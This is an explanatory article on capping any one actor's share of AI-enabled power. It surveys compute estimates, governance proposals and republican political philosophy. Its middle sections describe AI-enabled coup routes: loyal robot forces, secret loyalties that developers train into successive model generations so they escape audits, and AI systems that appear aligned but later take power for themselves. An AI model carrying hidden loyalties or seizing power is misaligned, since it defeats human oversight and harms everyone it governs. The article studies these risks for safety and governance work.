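# Permanent Caps on Any Single Actor's Share of AI-Enabled Power

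## What is a cap on AI-enabled power, and what danger is it meant to prevent?

A cap on AI-enabled power is a rule that no single actor may ever hold more than a set share of it. An actor has AI-enabled power if it can get its way against resistance because it controls AI systems, the chips they run on, or the forces and offices those systems operate. A simple cap might bar any actor from holding more than one third of the world's AI compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. Nobody has adopted a permanent cap of this kind, so most of what anyone can say about the idea comes from partial proposals, older limits on weapons, models of voting and bargaining, and a long argument in political philosophy about unchecked power.

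Even the one-sentence version leaves its drafters six things to settle. They have to decide who counts as an actor: a state, a company, a person, an AI system, or a group acting under one direction. They have to choose a quantity to cap and a limit. The one-sentence version limits each actor to one third of compute, but a cap could instead cover autonomous weapons or votes on a governing board. They also need a way for others to verify how much each actor holds, and a penalty for exceeding the limit. And they have to decide what permanence means, since most agreements between rivals lapse or let the parties withdraw.

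Even measuring computing capacity takes some care, because chips differ in speed. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, converts other chips to this unit by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplying by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore come to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The choice of unit affects the share each actor appears to hold. A news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, gives Epoch AI's estimate that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the capacity, because it relies on weaker chips.

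The choice of which actors to cap matters even more. Google is the largest corporate owner, with around 25% of all AI compute sold since 2022 according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, so a one-third cap on companies would not have forced any company to give anything up. The same cap on states would put the United States far over the limit. It acquired 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 and 78% of that added in the first half of 2026, 何 reports. The result also depends on whether the cap measures ownership or use. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, as estimated in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but owned very little of that hardware because it rents from cloud companies.

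### Shares, ceilings and bans

A share cap limits the fraction of a total that one actor may hold, while an absolute ceiling limits the amount, whatever others hold. The two can start at the same number and soon allow very different amounts. Epoch AI puts the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, a third of which is roughly 6.7 million. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. After one more year at that pace, the total would be 66 million, and a one-third share cap would allow 22 million. A ceiling that stayed at 6.7 million would by then limit each actor to about a tenth of the total, and a year later to about 3%. In practice, a ceiling would probably slow the total's growth, since the biggest buyers could no longer buy once they reached it, whereas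 under a share cap they could buy more as the total grew.

A drawback of a share cap is that an actor's compliance depends on what others do. Suppose three actors each hold a third of all compute and one scraps half its chips. The other two now hold 40% each and would breach any cap below that, despite having bought nothing. An absolute ceiling avoids this problem but has a worse one, because an actor that stays under the ceiling while its rivals collapse could end up with all the compute. If the worry is one actor overpowering the others, share is closer to what needs monitoring.

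Bringing an existing leader under a share cap also requires a larger change than it may seem. The end-of-2025 estimate 何 cites puts the United States at 75% of capacity, or 15 million H100-equivalents if the total is 20 million. To reach one third, it could transfer 8.3 million to others or scrap 12.5 million. Scrapping requires more because each chip destroyed also shrinks the total. Alternatively, it could stay at 15 million while everyone else grew from 5 million to 30 million, which would take about a year and a half at a 3.3-fold annual rate.

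Unlike a share cap, a ban or a slowdown binds everyone alike and leaves the ranking unchanged. A freeze on all chip purchases at the end of 2025, for example, would leave the United States with its three-quarters share. A share cap changes the ranking but doesn't slow development, so three actors with a third each could race to build very dangerous systems without breaking the rule. A cap therefore addresses lopsided power, and someone whose main fear is that AI systems will be unsafe in anybody's hands needs another rule, perhaps in addition to the cap.

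### Why AI could remove the old limits on power

Rulers have always needed soldiers to hold the streets, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can stall, leak, strike or refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this dependence spreads power through a society even under a dictator. Davidson gave an example in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. After one military coup in Ghana, the officers had the guns but could not keep the country functioning without other people's cooperation, and discontent was so widespread that the country returned to a more democratic government.

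Sufficiently capable AI would remove this dependence by doing those people's jobs. A leader would no longer have to win over soldiers who have sworn loyalty to a constitution, or give civil servants a justification they could accept. Davidson pointed out that existing American law might allow military robots to be programmed to obey the head of state as commander-in-chief. Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose most of their effect, and the new ruler could eventually do without the supporters who helped in the takeover.

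Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three routes to such a seizure of power. The most open is an AI workforce loyal to one leader, and it need not begin with a plot. In one scenario in the Forethought report, a military buys AI-controlled robots during a standoff with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots follow his orders, and there is great pressure to deploy them quickly. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority, and the robots then carry out some illegal orders.

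Secret loyalty is harder to detect in advance. A chief executive who has replaced most of the research staff with obedient AI systems could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and at some point an army would buy equipment that runs on one of them. The crucial tampering would have happened years earlier in the company's internal systems, where military inspectors were not looking. Before the report came out, researchers had already built "sleeper agent" models, which conceal an aim until they can act on it. Those demonstrations make it credible that a developer could build in a hidden loyalty, but it is still unknown whether the loyalty would survive many generations of models and a determined audit.

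The remaining route is exclusive access, in which a few people have much stronger AI than anyone else and use it to design weapons, hack the armed forces' own machines or outmanoeuvre political opponents. Forethought expects access to narrow in two ways. The number of leading projects could fall as costs rise, as governments merge projects for security, or as one project automates its own research and gets far ahead of the others. Inside each project, fewer people would have access to the strongest systems, because safety rules would keep most employees out while executives demanded exemptions, and because AI would replace the human researchers who now need access.

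Much of this danger depends on how fast AI improves. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would deliver three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research. In that case, a project four months ahead would have a lead like the one ChatGPT had over GPT-2, a model that could barely hold a conversation. If progress is slower, a lead of a few months matters much less. The three researchers also list trends that work against exclusive access, including a growing number of developers near the frontier, cheap imitation of leading models and theft of them. They judge these trends weaker than the ones that favor it. A reader who disagrees has less reason to worry about exclusive access, but not necessarily less reason to worry about loyal robots.

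A cap on any one actor's share of world compute would help most against exclusive access, at least when one state or company is pulling away from the rest. It would do little to stop a head of state from automating the national army, which might take far less than a third of the world's chips. To prevent that, Forethought recommends that no one person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Orders would pass through human officers who each command a small group of machines, or large groups of machines would act only when several senior people approved. This is also a cap, but it applies to the military force one person directs, and the limit is set by how much force a coup would take.

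The share needed to seize power may be small. Davidson's interviewer on AXRP objected that a general with two thirds of an army ought to beat one with a third. Davidson agreed, provided the two thirds know that they are all on the same side. In most coups they don't. The plotters seize a radio station and some important buildings and announce that the army is with them, and officers who privately disagree go along because everyone else seems to. He thought that a tenth of the forces could be enough, or a tenth of the AI systems if the others were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. A limit of one third may therefore be reckless for armed robots inside a single country, even if it is sensible for compute among rival states. Secret loyalties make any limit harder to enforce, because AI systems that an inspector attributes to three owners may in fact obey a fourth person.

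### From one country to the world

The three routes concern the seizure of one state, but Forethought argues that if AI progress is very fast, the leading country might come to dominate all the others. Whoever had seized that country could then control the rest of the world, perhaps indefinitely. Governments that wanted to subdue their neighbours have needed recruits willing to fight, taxpayers willing to pay and, usually, allies. AI could replace much of that support, just as it could within a country. A state might not even have to attack anyone if its economy outgrew everyone else's.

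The holder of the power could also be an AI system. People might attempt a coup using AI systems that only appear to share their aims, and those systems might later take power for themselves. Forethought mentions this possibility briefly. A cap that counted only human owners would miss it. For example, three companies could each hold a third of the world's compute, well within the cap, while all running copies of one model that was pursuing its own goals. Those copies should count as a single actor holding all the compute.

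A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overpower everyone else. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that whether a technology provides such a lead depends on the opposition, so one that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now.

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the word, writes in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) that a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each be one.

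A multipolar world has several independent centres of power, none able to overrule the rest. A share cap is meant to keep the world that way, although two actors with a third of the power each could still join forces to overrule the others.

The nearest historical case of a decisive advantage may be the American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945, though people disagree about whether it was one. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading-group discussion, one commenter suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly restocking. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have survived losing a few cities too. Grace found the first scenario plausible but added that a small group inside the American state could hardly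 have taken over the world that way, because too many other people would have had to cooperate. AI might remove the need for their cooperation.

Advocates of a cap want it in place before anyone gains a decisive technological lead, because nobody could force the leader to accept one afterwards. Bostrom observes that an agency with such a lead could use it to stop others from catching up, and that a singleton, once formed, might be stable forever. He also says that an arrangement made in advance could share the benefits more fairly than one imposed by a victor. But the arrangement he has in mind is itself a singleton, and he sees real advantages in a good one, so he agrees with the cap's advocates about timing but not clearly about anything else.

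Forethought adds a reason for powerful people to agree early. While nobody knows who will be able to seize power, everyone has an interest in making sure that nobody can, and actors who are still strong can hold one another to the agreement. Existing safeguards are also harder to remove than new ones are to block, and some leaders would seize power only if the chance came without their seeking it. The argument is strongest when nobody can predict who will win, so it is less persuasive to a country that is acquiring 78% of the world's new AI compute than to one with a tenth of the capacity.

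## Which limits have actually been proposed?

No government has endorsed a maximum share of AI-enabled power for any actor. Among proposals published since mid-2025, Nick Bostrom's comes closest to a numerical cap, but it covers only the ownership of a single company. He suggests that no foreign country should own more than, say, 20% of it. Other writers would spread power by slowing AI down, publishing research, dividing up votes or restricting what a dominant project may do. Some of these measures could make a takeover much harder, but almost all of them would allow one actor to hold most of the world's AI-enabled power.

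### Plan A

The most detailed proposal is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, usually called Plan A, which six writers published in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story about what they think governments should do. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people in every way, arrives in 2040 instead of about 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six, said in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that their estimates of the chance that governments will do anything like this range from 5% to 20%.

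Plan A spreads AI among companies mainly by making research public. Companies would have to publish how they train their models and what goes on in their research data centres, though data centres that serve customers would stay private. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an EA Forum post, defines the rule as letting everyone see whatever any AI researcher can see and run whatever experiment any AI researcher can run. The leading companies would lose their secret methods, and the agreement would also forbid them to extend their lead by automating their own research. The team expects dozens of companies worldwide to catch up as a result. Outsiders could also check whether a company had trained its models to obey one person, which would help guard against secret loyalties.

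Kokotajlo doesn't think having many companies is enough. He points out that a dozen chief executives and three presidents could still get together and run everything. He also concedes that even full transparency might not stop a president who wanted to become a dictator.

Equal access to methods would still leave power unequal, because whoever owns more chips can run more copies of the same AI. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American compute advantage over China at about nine to one and argues that, as AI improves, extra compute increasingly provides extra researchers and workers. Parrack means this to reassure Americans that they can safely slow down, but it also gives anyone worried about lopsided power a reason to want a limit on chips as well.

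Plan A limits chips through cap-and-trade. Governments restrict how many chips and robots their countries may add, and companies buy tradable permits to add them. Kokotajlo describes a limit of one doubling a year in the interview, but the plan's own text allows production to grow fourfold a year, as quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and yearly installations grew 2.7-fold. A limit of one doubling a year would have slowed that growth considerably, while a fourfold limit on production would not have slowed it at all.

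The permits are generous in absolute terms. In the passage the review quotes, the United States is allowed 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, over 300 times what it had at the end of 2025, and 80 million robots. Demand is still so high that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

Like any slowdown that applies equally to everyone, a common limit on growth would leave the United States with its three-quarters share, but it can prevent the gap from widening. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives the example of the American economy growing by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, which would increase the ratio between them about ninefold in a decade.

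*Plan A by AI 2040* calls the robot limits the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. To narrow the existing gap between China and the United States, negotiators would have to give the two countries different allowances. A per-capita limit would reduce China's lead. The United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already had. Anyone drafting a share cap would face the same dispute.

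Tradable permits don't restrain any particular company unless the rules also limit how many permits one buyer may hold, because the richest company can otherwise buy the most. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose tradable limits for a different purpose, to reward efficient use of computing and give academics and smaller companies a better chance.

Most of the permit fees in Plan A would go to American adults as a "citizen's dividend", which Kokotajlo sees as a way to spread economic power. The payments would start at $45,000 a person in 2032 and reach $1 million by 2035, according to extracts from the plan on the brokerage site Webull. Adults in other countries, except China, would receive an average of $1,200 a year. The dividend would spread wealth, mostly within the United States, but would not give recipients a vote over the AI systems.

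Each government would regulate its own companies and check on the others, with no global regulator above them. Alexander describes the remaining countries as observers with hardly any vote. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for having no procedure for settling disputes between governments. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way to build AI that learns on the job, and the world has to decide whether to allow more work on it. Without a procedure, the outcome would depend on the governments' bargaining strength, and Plan A doesn't limit how unequal their strength can be. The last resort is for each side to destroy the other's new chips.

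Plan A is also temporary. Once researchers have solved alignment, which the team guesses could happen around 2040, governments would give AI systems the final say over things like the use of nuclear weapons.

### Limits on ownership and votes

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) would spread power by letting people worldwide buy shares in the companies that build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do more or less any job a person can. Rival governments could invest too, which would give them a stake in the first AGI and less reason to race for their own or to attack it. In his worked example, a single American company develops AGI, and foreign governments and their citizens may buy its shares up to "some high limit, such as 20% for any single country". He mentions the limit only when describing foreign investors, so it apparently would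 not apply to Americans.

A limit on shares may not limit control, because Bostrom allows some shares to carry many more votes than others. His example classes have 1, 10 and 1,000 votes a share, and all receive profits. Suppose the company issues a million one-vote shares and a thousand 1,000-vote shares. The owners of the 1,000-vote shares would have half the votes with about 0.1% of the shares. A foreign country that owned 20% of the company's shares, all one-vote, would have only about 10% of the votes. Bostrom would ideally like both profits and votes to be widely distributed, but he suggests giving the 1,000-vote shares to founders and other key parties.

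He mainly compares the shareholding model with a nationalised American project, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He puts it at 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership. A national project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because the other 95.8% of humanity would have none. He has a point that the shareholding model is less unequal, but it is still very unequal, and the figure for share ownership leaves out any concentration of votes.

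The single-company version could also concentrate power in the company itself. Bostrom suggests that governments might give it a big lead by subsidising it, holding back its competitors and letting it buy them up. No foreign country would own more than 20% of the company, but the company could have nearly all the most capable AI. The American government would promise not to nationalise it but could still block its products or halt development. Bostrom also describes a version with several companies, which is closer to the present situation. He doesn't choose between the two versions, and neither has an end date.

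Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international satellite organisation, in which a group of mostly democratic countries would develop AGI together. One stated aim is that no single country should control superintelligence. The United States would still get 52% of the votes, mainly because it would be unlikely to join otherwise, and half the project's compute would be located there.

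Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as what values to train into the AI, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The other founders would have 15% of the equity between them, so with their help the United States would only just reach two thirds of the votes. But companies could buy some of the remaining equity without getting votes. If they bought the whole 23% on sale and the rules counted only equity that carries votes, the American share of the votes would rise to 52 out of 77, or 67.5%. The United States could then reach two thirds alone, and the only remaining check would be the founding members' agreement, which the draft treaty in the appendix does not require.

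Members would also need the project's approval to train any model using more than 10^27 arithmetic operations (FLOP). The arrangement would be provisional. A permanent one would replace it within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. The leader would start with a majority, and the members would settle the permanent rules after AGI had arrived or when it might be close.

### Limits on what a project may do

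Another way to restrain a monopoly is to let it train AI but not use it. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson discuss this in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They think merging the Western projects would probably be a mistake because it would concentrate too much power, but they are very unsure and look for ways to make a merged project less dangerous. Governments could forbid the merged project to make money, buy advertising, invest in the media or lobby politicians. A fuller version would limit the project to safety testing and pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. More than five companies would then adapt the model and compete to sell it.

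This would stop the project from charging monopoly prices or using its profits to influence politics. The project would still do all the West's frontier training, so it would exceed any cap on one actor's share of that training, and its staff would get each new model first. Hadshar and Davidson also note that a government can repeal such rules more easily than it can remove real competitors, and they ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the rules.

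*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes adding a competitor rather than capping the leaders' shares. Countries other than the United States and China would build a frontier AI project together, much as European countries built Airbus. If it succeeded, it would reduce both leaders' shares without anyone having to enforce a limit, but the United States and China would be free to pull ahead again.

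### Limits that bind everyone alike

Many of the stricter proposals restrict AI development itself, whoever is doing it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early example. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban dangerous research and training runs above set amounts of computation, and track chips to verify compliance. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, part of a draft treaty, would require owners to move any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. A country with 90% of the world's chips could obey all of these rules if it kept the chips where inspectors could see them and didn't use them for forbidden training.

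Compute reallocation is easier to mistake for a share cap because it sets a percentage limit, but the limit applies to how each company uses its own compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each AI company use no more than, for example, 15% of its compute to make AI more capable. In the paper's illustration, a company cuts that work from 64% of its compute to about 20% and serves more customers instead, and an independent auditor checks its figures. A company with 2 million chips could still use 300,000 of them for this research, while one with 200,000 chips could use only 30,000, so the ratio between them would stay at ten to one. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year, which they would use to negotiate something more durable. Such a limit could also help prevent a project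 from gaining a sudden lead by automating its own research.

The idea closest to a cap on countries is "GPU arms control", which is barely developed. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, lists it among the alternatives that still need a detailed scenario. Countries would agree to limit how many AI chips they own or how many they add, as they once did with weapons. Limits set as fractions of the world total would cap each country's share, but Larsen suggests no fractions.

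### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it limits | Whom it binds | Level | How long | Who decides or checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Growth in chips and robots; secrecy in research | Countries in the deal and their companies | Twofold or fourfold growth a year, depending on the account | Until about 2040 | National governments, mainly the US and China |
| Open global investment (Bostrom) | Foreign shareholding in an AGI company | Each foreign country | 20%, as an illustration | No end date | Shareholders and the host government |
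| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Votes; large training runs outside the project | Member countries | US 52% of votes; 10^27 FLOP without approval | Five years after AGI or 2045, whichever is sooner | Members, by weighted vote |
| Single Western project (Forethought) | Selling services, advertising, lobbying | The project | Outright ban | No end date | Sponsoring government |
| Superintelligence ban (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*) | Large training runs and dangerous research | Everyone in the agreement | Fixed amounts of computation | Open-ended | Coalition led by the US and China |
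| Compute reallocation (Larsen and Dean) | Research to make AI more capable | Each AI company | For example, 15% of its own compute | Until a more durable policy replaces it | Independent auditors check |
| GPU arms control (Larsen) | Number of chips owned or added | Countries | None suggested | None suggested | Parties to the agreement |

None of these proposals would permanently cap any one actor's share of total AI-enabled power. They also lack a method for adding an actor's chips, armed robots and votes into one total, and a rule for what an actor must give up if its share grows too large.

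## Is great power wrong even when its holder behaves well?

An actor with most of the world's AI-enabled power might never threaten anyone. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party, would still object to its position. They think people are unfree whenever someone else could interfere with them at will, however well that person behaves. If they are right, there is a case for restraining power that doesn't depend on predicting a coup, though it may not be a case for capping anyone's share.

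Their standard example is a slave with a kind master. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the master could whip his slaves for no reason but mostly leaves them alone. These slaves have a fair amount of freedom if freedom means non-interference, since nobody is stopping them from doing as they like. But they lack freedom in the sense of non-domination, because they do everything by his permission. He may change his mind, or die and leave them to a crueller heir.

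Someone can also interfere without dominating. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, retells an example in which a person who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to the alcohol cabinet, and the friend promises to return it only on 24 hours' notice. The friend interferes by holding on to the key but doesn't dominate the drinker, because the drinker set the terms.

The philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to revive this idea. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defined domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in certain choices that another person is in a position to make. He later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled", and *On the People's Terms* (2012) argues that a state can coerce its citizens without dominating them if they share equally in controlling it. The historian Quentin Skinner's *Liberty before Liberalism* (1998) traced the same idea to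 seventeenth-century English opponents of the crown, who objected to the king's discretionary powers whether or not he used them.

Frank Lovett argues in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) that people suffer more domination the harder it is for them to leave the relationship, the more unequal the power is, and the less any effective rules constrain the stronger party. A share cap would reduce the inequality of power, but it would not directly make leaving easier or strengthen the rules.

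### From the kind master to a cap

None of these writers proposed a cap on AI-enabled power. To derive one from their work, an advocate would need something like this argument:

1. It is wrong for anyone to have uncontrolled power to interfere in other people's basic liberties, even if they never use it.
2. An actor with more than a certain share of AI-enabled power would have that kind of power.
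3. Nothing short of a limit on its share would bring the power under control.
4. Under the limit, nobody would have such power.
5. So no actor should hold more than that share.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject premise 1. They think a master reduces a slave's freedom only to the extent that the master is likely to interfere, so one who will almost certainly leave the slave alone takes away very little freedom. According to Goldwater, they concede that interference is then a matter of likelihood and does not follow from being a slave. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, asks whether the two sides are describing different things, since unchecked power and likely interference may tend to occur together.

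Pettit's best reply is that if freedom depends only on the probability of interference, a slave can become freer by flattering his master, which seems a strange way to win freedom. Carter and Kramer can answer that a slave who has to flatter his master loses other options, such as speaking his mind and then going about his business unpunished. This covers many cases, but it doesn't explain what is wrong when the master is so good-natured that the slave has no need to flatter him.

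The disagreement matters less when power lasts. Suppose an AI-enabled ruler, or whoever succeeds him, has a 1% chance of turning cruel each year. The chance of this happening at least once in a century is about 63%. Someone who cares only about probability therefore has good reason to worry about a permanent advantage, but would also want evidence that a cap removes more risk than it adds. Lovett and Pettit (2019) explain in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that republicans care about probability too. They want protection that would probably hold if the powerful party turned hostile, however unlikely that hostility is.

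### Is the real complaint about inferiority?

In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) agrees that something is wrong with the slave's position but thinks republicans have misdescribed it. In Kolodny's view, people object to standing below someone else in a social hierarchy. *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (Kolodny 2025), a reply to critics, calls the concern with domination "an unstable amalgam" of that objection and a wish for protection from invasion.

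One part of Kolodny's theory fits a share cap better than anything in Pettit's. On this view, a person can be someone's inferior without being under that person's power, by having less power than they do over everyone else. This compares how much power people hold, as a share does. But it points towards equal power, and a cap of one third would still leave most people with almost none. Kolodny also allows large inequalities if they are brief, easy to escape or narrow in scope, or if everyone has an equal opportunity to influence how the powerful act.

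Kolodny also thinks that only human beings can be superior or inferior to one another. On this view, the head of an AI company could be your superior, but the company couldn't, and neither could an AI system that ruled everyone alike. He could object to an AI ruler on other grounds, such as the harm it might do, but his complaint about inferiority supports limits on individuals much more clearly than limits on states, companies or machines.

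In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit replies with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that if Torvald were entirely well disposed towards her and regretted having the power, Kolodny would have to regard her problem as solved, even though she would still depend on his goodwill. With armed robots, dependence seems a more serious problem than low rank, because even a modest commander could turn the robots on people at any time.

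### Checks instead of caps

Premise 2 is probably true at some share, but nobody can derive that share from republican theory. Pettit objects to power over basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others and managing one's own affairs. A company with 60% of the world's compute might use it all to design drugs, while a police force with 0.01% might be able to watch and arrest anyone in the country. The police would be the greater threat to those liberties, but a cap on compute wouldn't constrain them.

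The argument for a cap is weakest at premise 3, because republicans object only to uncontrolled power. Pettit's own remedies for an overly powerful state don't reduce its strength. He would have a constitution protect the right to leave, to keep the state from trapping people. He would also require general laws that apply equally to everyone, upheld by independent courts, to keep it from singling out individuals. Elections, protests and legal challenges would stop it from making whatever laws it liked.

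He also proposes a test for whether these controls are good enough. If the government decides to build a prison near your house, you should have good reason to think it was just tough luck and not the result of ill will towards you. A government with every tank in the country could pass this test. So could a national AI project with all the country's most advanced chips, provided that citizens, courts and legislators really controlled it.

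Constitutional limits work only if something makes the government obey them. In Simpson's account of Pettit, the final safeguard is the people's readiness to resist, first by voting and protest, then by civil disobedience, and finally by revolution. That safeguard depends partly on rulers' need for soldiers and workers. If AI removed that need, a government might be able to ignore its constitution. The best republican argument for limiting how much power any actor holds is therefore that someone outside the government must keep enough practical power to make it comply.

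The political scientist Daniel Deudney examines this side of republicanism in *Bounding Power* (2007). Many writers on international relations treat anarchy (no authority over states) and hierarchy (one authority above the rest) as the only choices. Deudney adds "negarchy", an order in which, as a Carnegie Council review explains, mutual restraints do much to keep relationships orderly. He seeks security from both war with other states and despotism at home.

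Deudney's main historical example, in *The Philadelphian system* (1995), is the American Union between 1787 and 1861. The states gave up much of their freedom to act alone, but the federal government did not become their master. Its branches checked one another, and the states kept powers of their own. The restraint also depended on who held weapons, since the state militias were large compared with the small peacetime federal army. In *Bounding Power*, Deudney extends the reasoning to the whole world, arguing that people need mutual restraint over a larger area as technology makes them more dangerous to one another at a distance.

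This arrangement is a real alternative to both a world of unrestrained AI powers and a world government, and it requires no numerical cap on territory, population or wealth. The Union's closest equivalent to a share cap was the Senate, where each state had two votes regardless of size. But the Union also contained nearly four million enslaved people by 1860. The restraints that protected the states from one another and from Washington also protected the slaveholders, and the arrangement ended in civil war. Powerful actors can restrain one another well while the people under them have no protection.

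The republican case for a cap is stronger between countries than within one. Inside a democracy, courts and voters can control a large concentration of power, so the priority is to stop any one person from commanding enough armed AI to defy them. But a Kenyan has no vote in American elections and no court that could make the US government obey. Protection from a dominant state therefore has to depend more on other countries' ability to resist it, which supports keeping the largest state's share small enough for them to do so. How small that is depends on military and economic facts, and there is no special reason to set the cap at one third.

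### Three masters in place of one

A cap could also leave people with several masters, which is the problem with premise 4. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, none strong enough to interfere alone, though any two could together. If one is eager to attack and the other two refuse, the slave is clearly at the mercy of those two. Simpson thinks the slave is unfree even if all three are benevolent, because he still has reason to ingratiate himself with them and only their goodwill protects him.

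Everyone is in this position, since some group could always join forces and overpower any individual. Simpson turns this into a dilemma for Pettit. If people have the power to act together even before they join forces, citizens can resist their government, but they can also dominate any individual citizen. If they lack that power until they join forces, they can't control the government, and it dominates them. Either way nobody is free in the republican sense, and Simpson concludes that freedom has to depend partly on other people's virtue.

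Lovett and Pettit reply that people can want the same thing without being able to do it together. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park that many people live near. Any two of them could attack her, and two of them might even want to. But these two can't act as a team unless each knows the other is willing and they have some plan for meeting. In a healthy democracy, citizens know that others will support them if they protest against a government that breaks the constitution, but they have no such understanding about attacking joggers. More recently, Pettit uses the example of drivers, who can jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no plan for jointly attacking cyclists.

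This answer works well when the possible conspirators are millions of strangers. It is much less reassuring if three actors hold nearly all AI-enabled power, because their leaders would know one another and could quickly agree on a plan. Lovett and Pettit concede that a few masters might easily come together, and that the slave would then have good reason to fear them. They would say that the slave faces a high probability of domination, not domination itself, but that distinction would matter little to a small country facing three AI powers. To protect outsiders, a cap would have to leave them some power of their own. A central enforcer strong enough to break up a coalition might itself be able to dominate everyone.

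The masters might also be machines. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that once computers had control, people might be lucky if the machines kept them as pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow uses Pettit's theory to argue that this would be slavery even if the machines were kind. People would not be free under a friendly superintelligence, because they would survive only as long as it stayed friendly.

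Sparrow considers a superintelligence that consults people and does what they ask. People would still be free only if they could stop it when it no longer listened, and it could presumably defeat the attempt. Sparrow doubts that its makers could design it to be incapable of wanting to harm anyone, and points out that making its motives permanent would also make any mistakes in them permanent. If the makers succeeded, the comparison with a master would be weaker, since a master can change his mind.

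Sparrow considers the danger a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. A share cap would not remove it. Three superintelligences with a third of the power each might keep one another in check, but human beings would still depend on all three. People would be free in the republican sense only if they, and not just rival machines, could overrule the superintelligences.

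### Limits on wealth

Limitarianism, the view that nobody should be richer than some upper limit, comes closer to a numerical cap. Ingrid Robeyns, the philosopher who named it, gave two main arguments in *Having Too Much* (2017). One is that very rich people can turn money into political influence through donations, lobbying and media ownership. The other is that beyond a certain point extra money does nothing for its owner's flourishing but could meet other people's urgent needs. In her 2024 book *Limitarianism*, she suggests a political limit of roughly 10 million dollars or euros per person.

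Her argument about needs supports an absolute ceiling on what a person owns, but it transfers badly to AI. Unlike a billionaire's fifth house, which may do nobody much good, a cloud company's millionth chip may be running a hospital's software. States and companies also don't have lives that can go well or badly in the way a person's can, so there is no obvious point at which they have enough.

The argument about political influence applies better to AI, and it favours a share cap. How much influence a fortune buys depends on what everyone else can spend, and the influence gained from AI systems that write propaganda or lobby officials similarly depends on what systems everyone else has. A critic can say that the law should stop money from buying influence without limiting fortunes. Robeyns answers that much of the influence is informal and would get round such rules. This answer is reasonable,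 but it justifies limits on the people who own or control AI companies and gives little guidance on how much compute the United States or China should have.

### Keeping more than one set of values

A cap might also be a precaution against moral error. People have confidently held moral views that later seemed terrible, such as the defense of slavery, and whoever controlled advanced AI could impose today's mistakes on everyone for a very long time. Dividing power among actors with different values would make it more likely that at least some of it was held by actors with good values.

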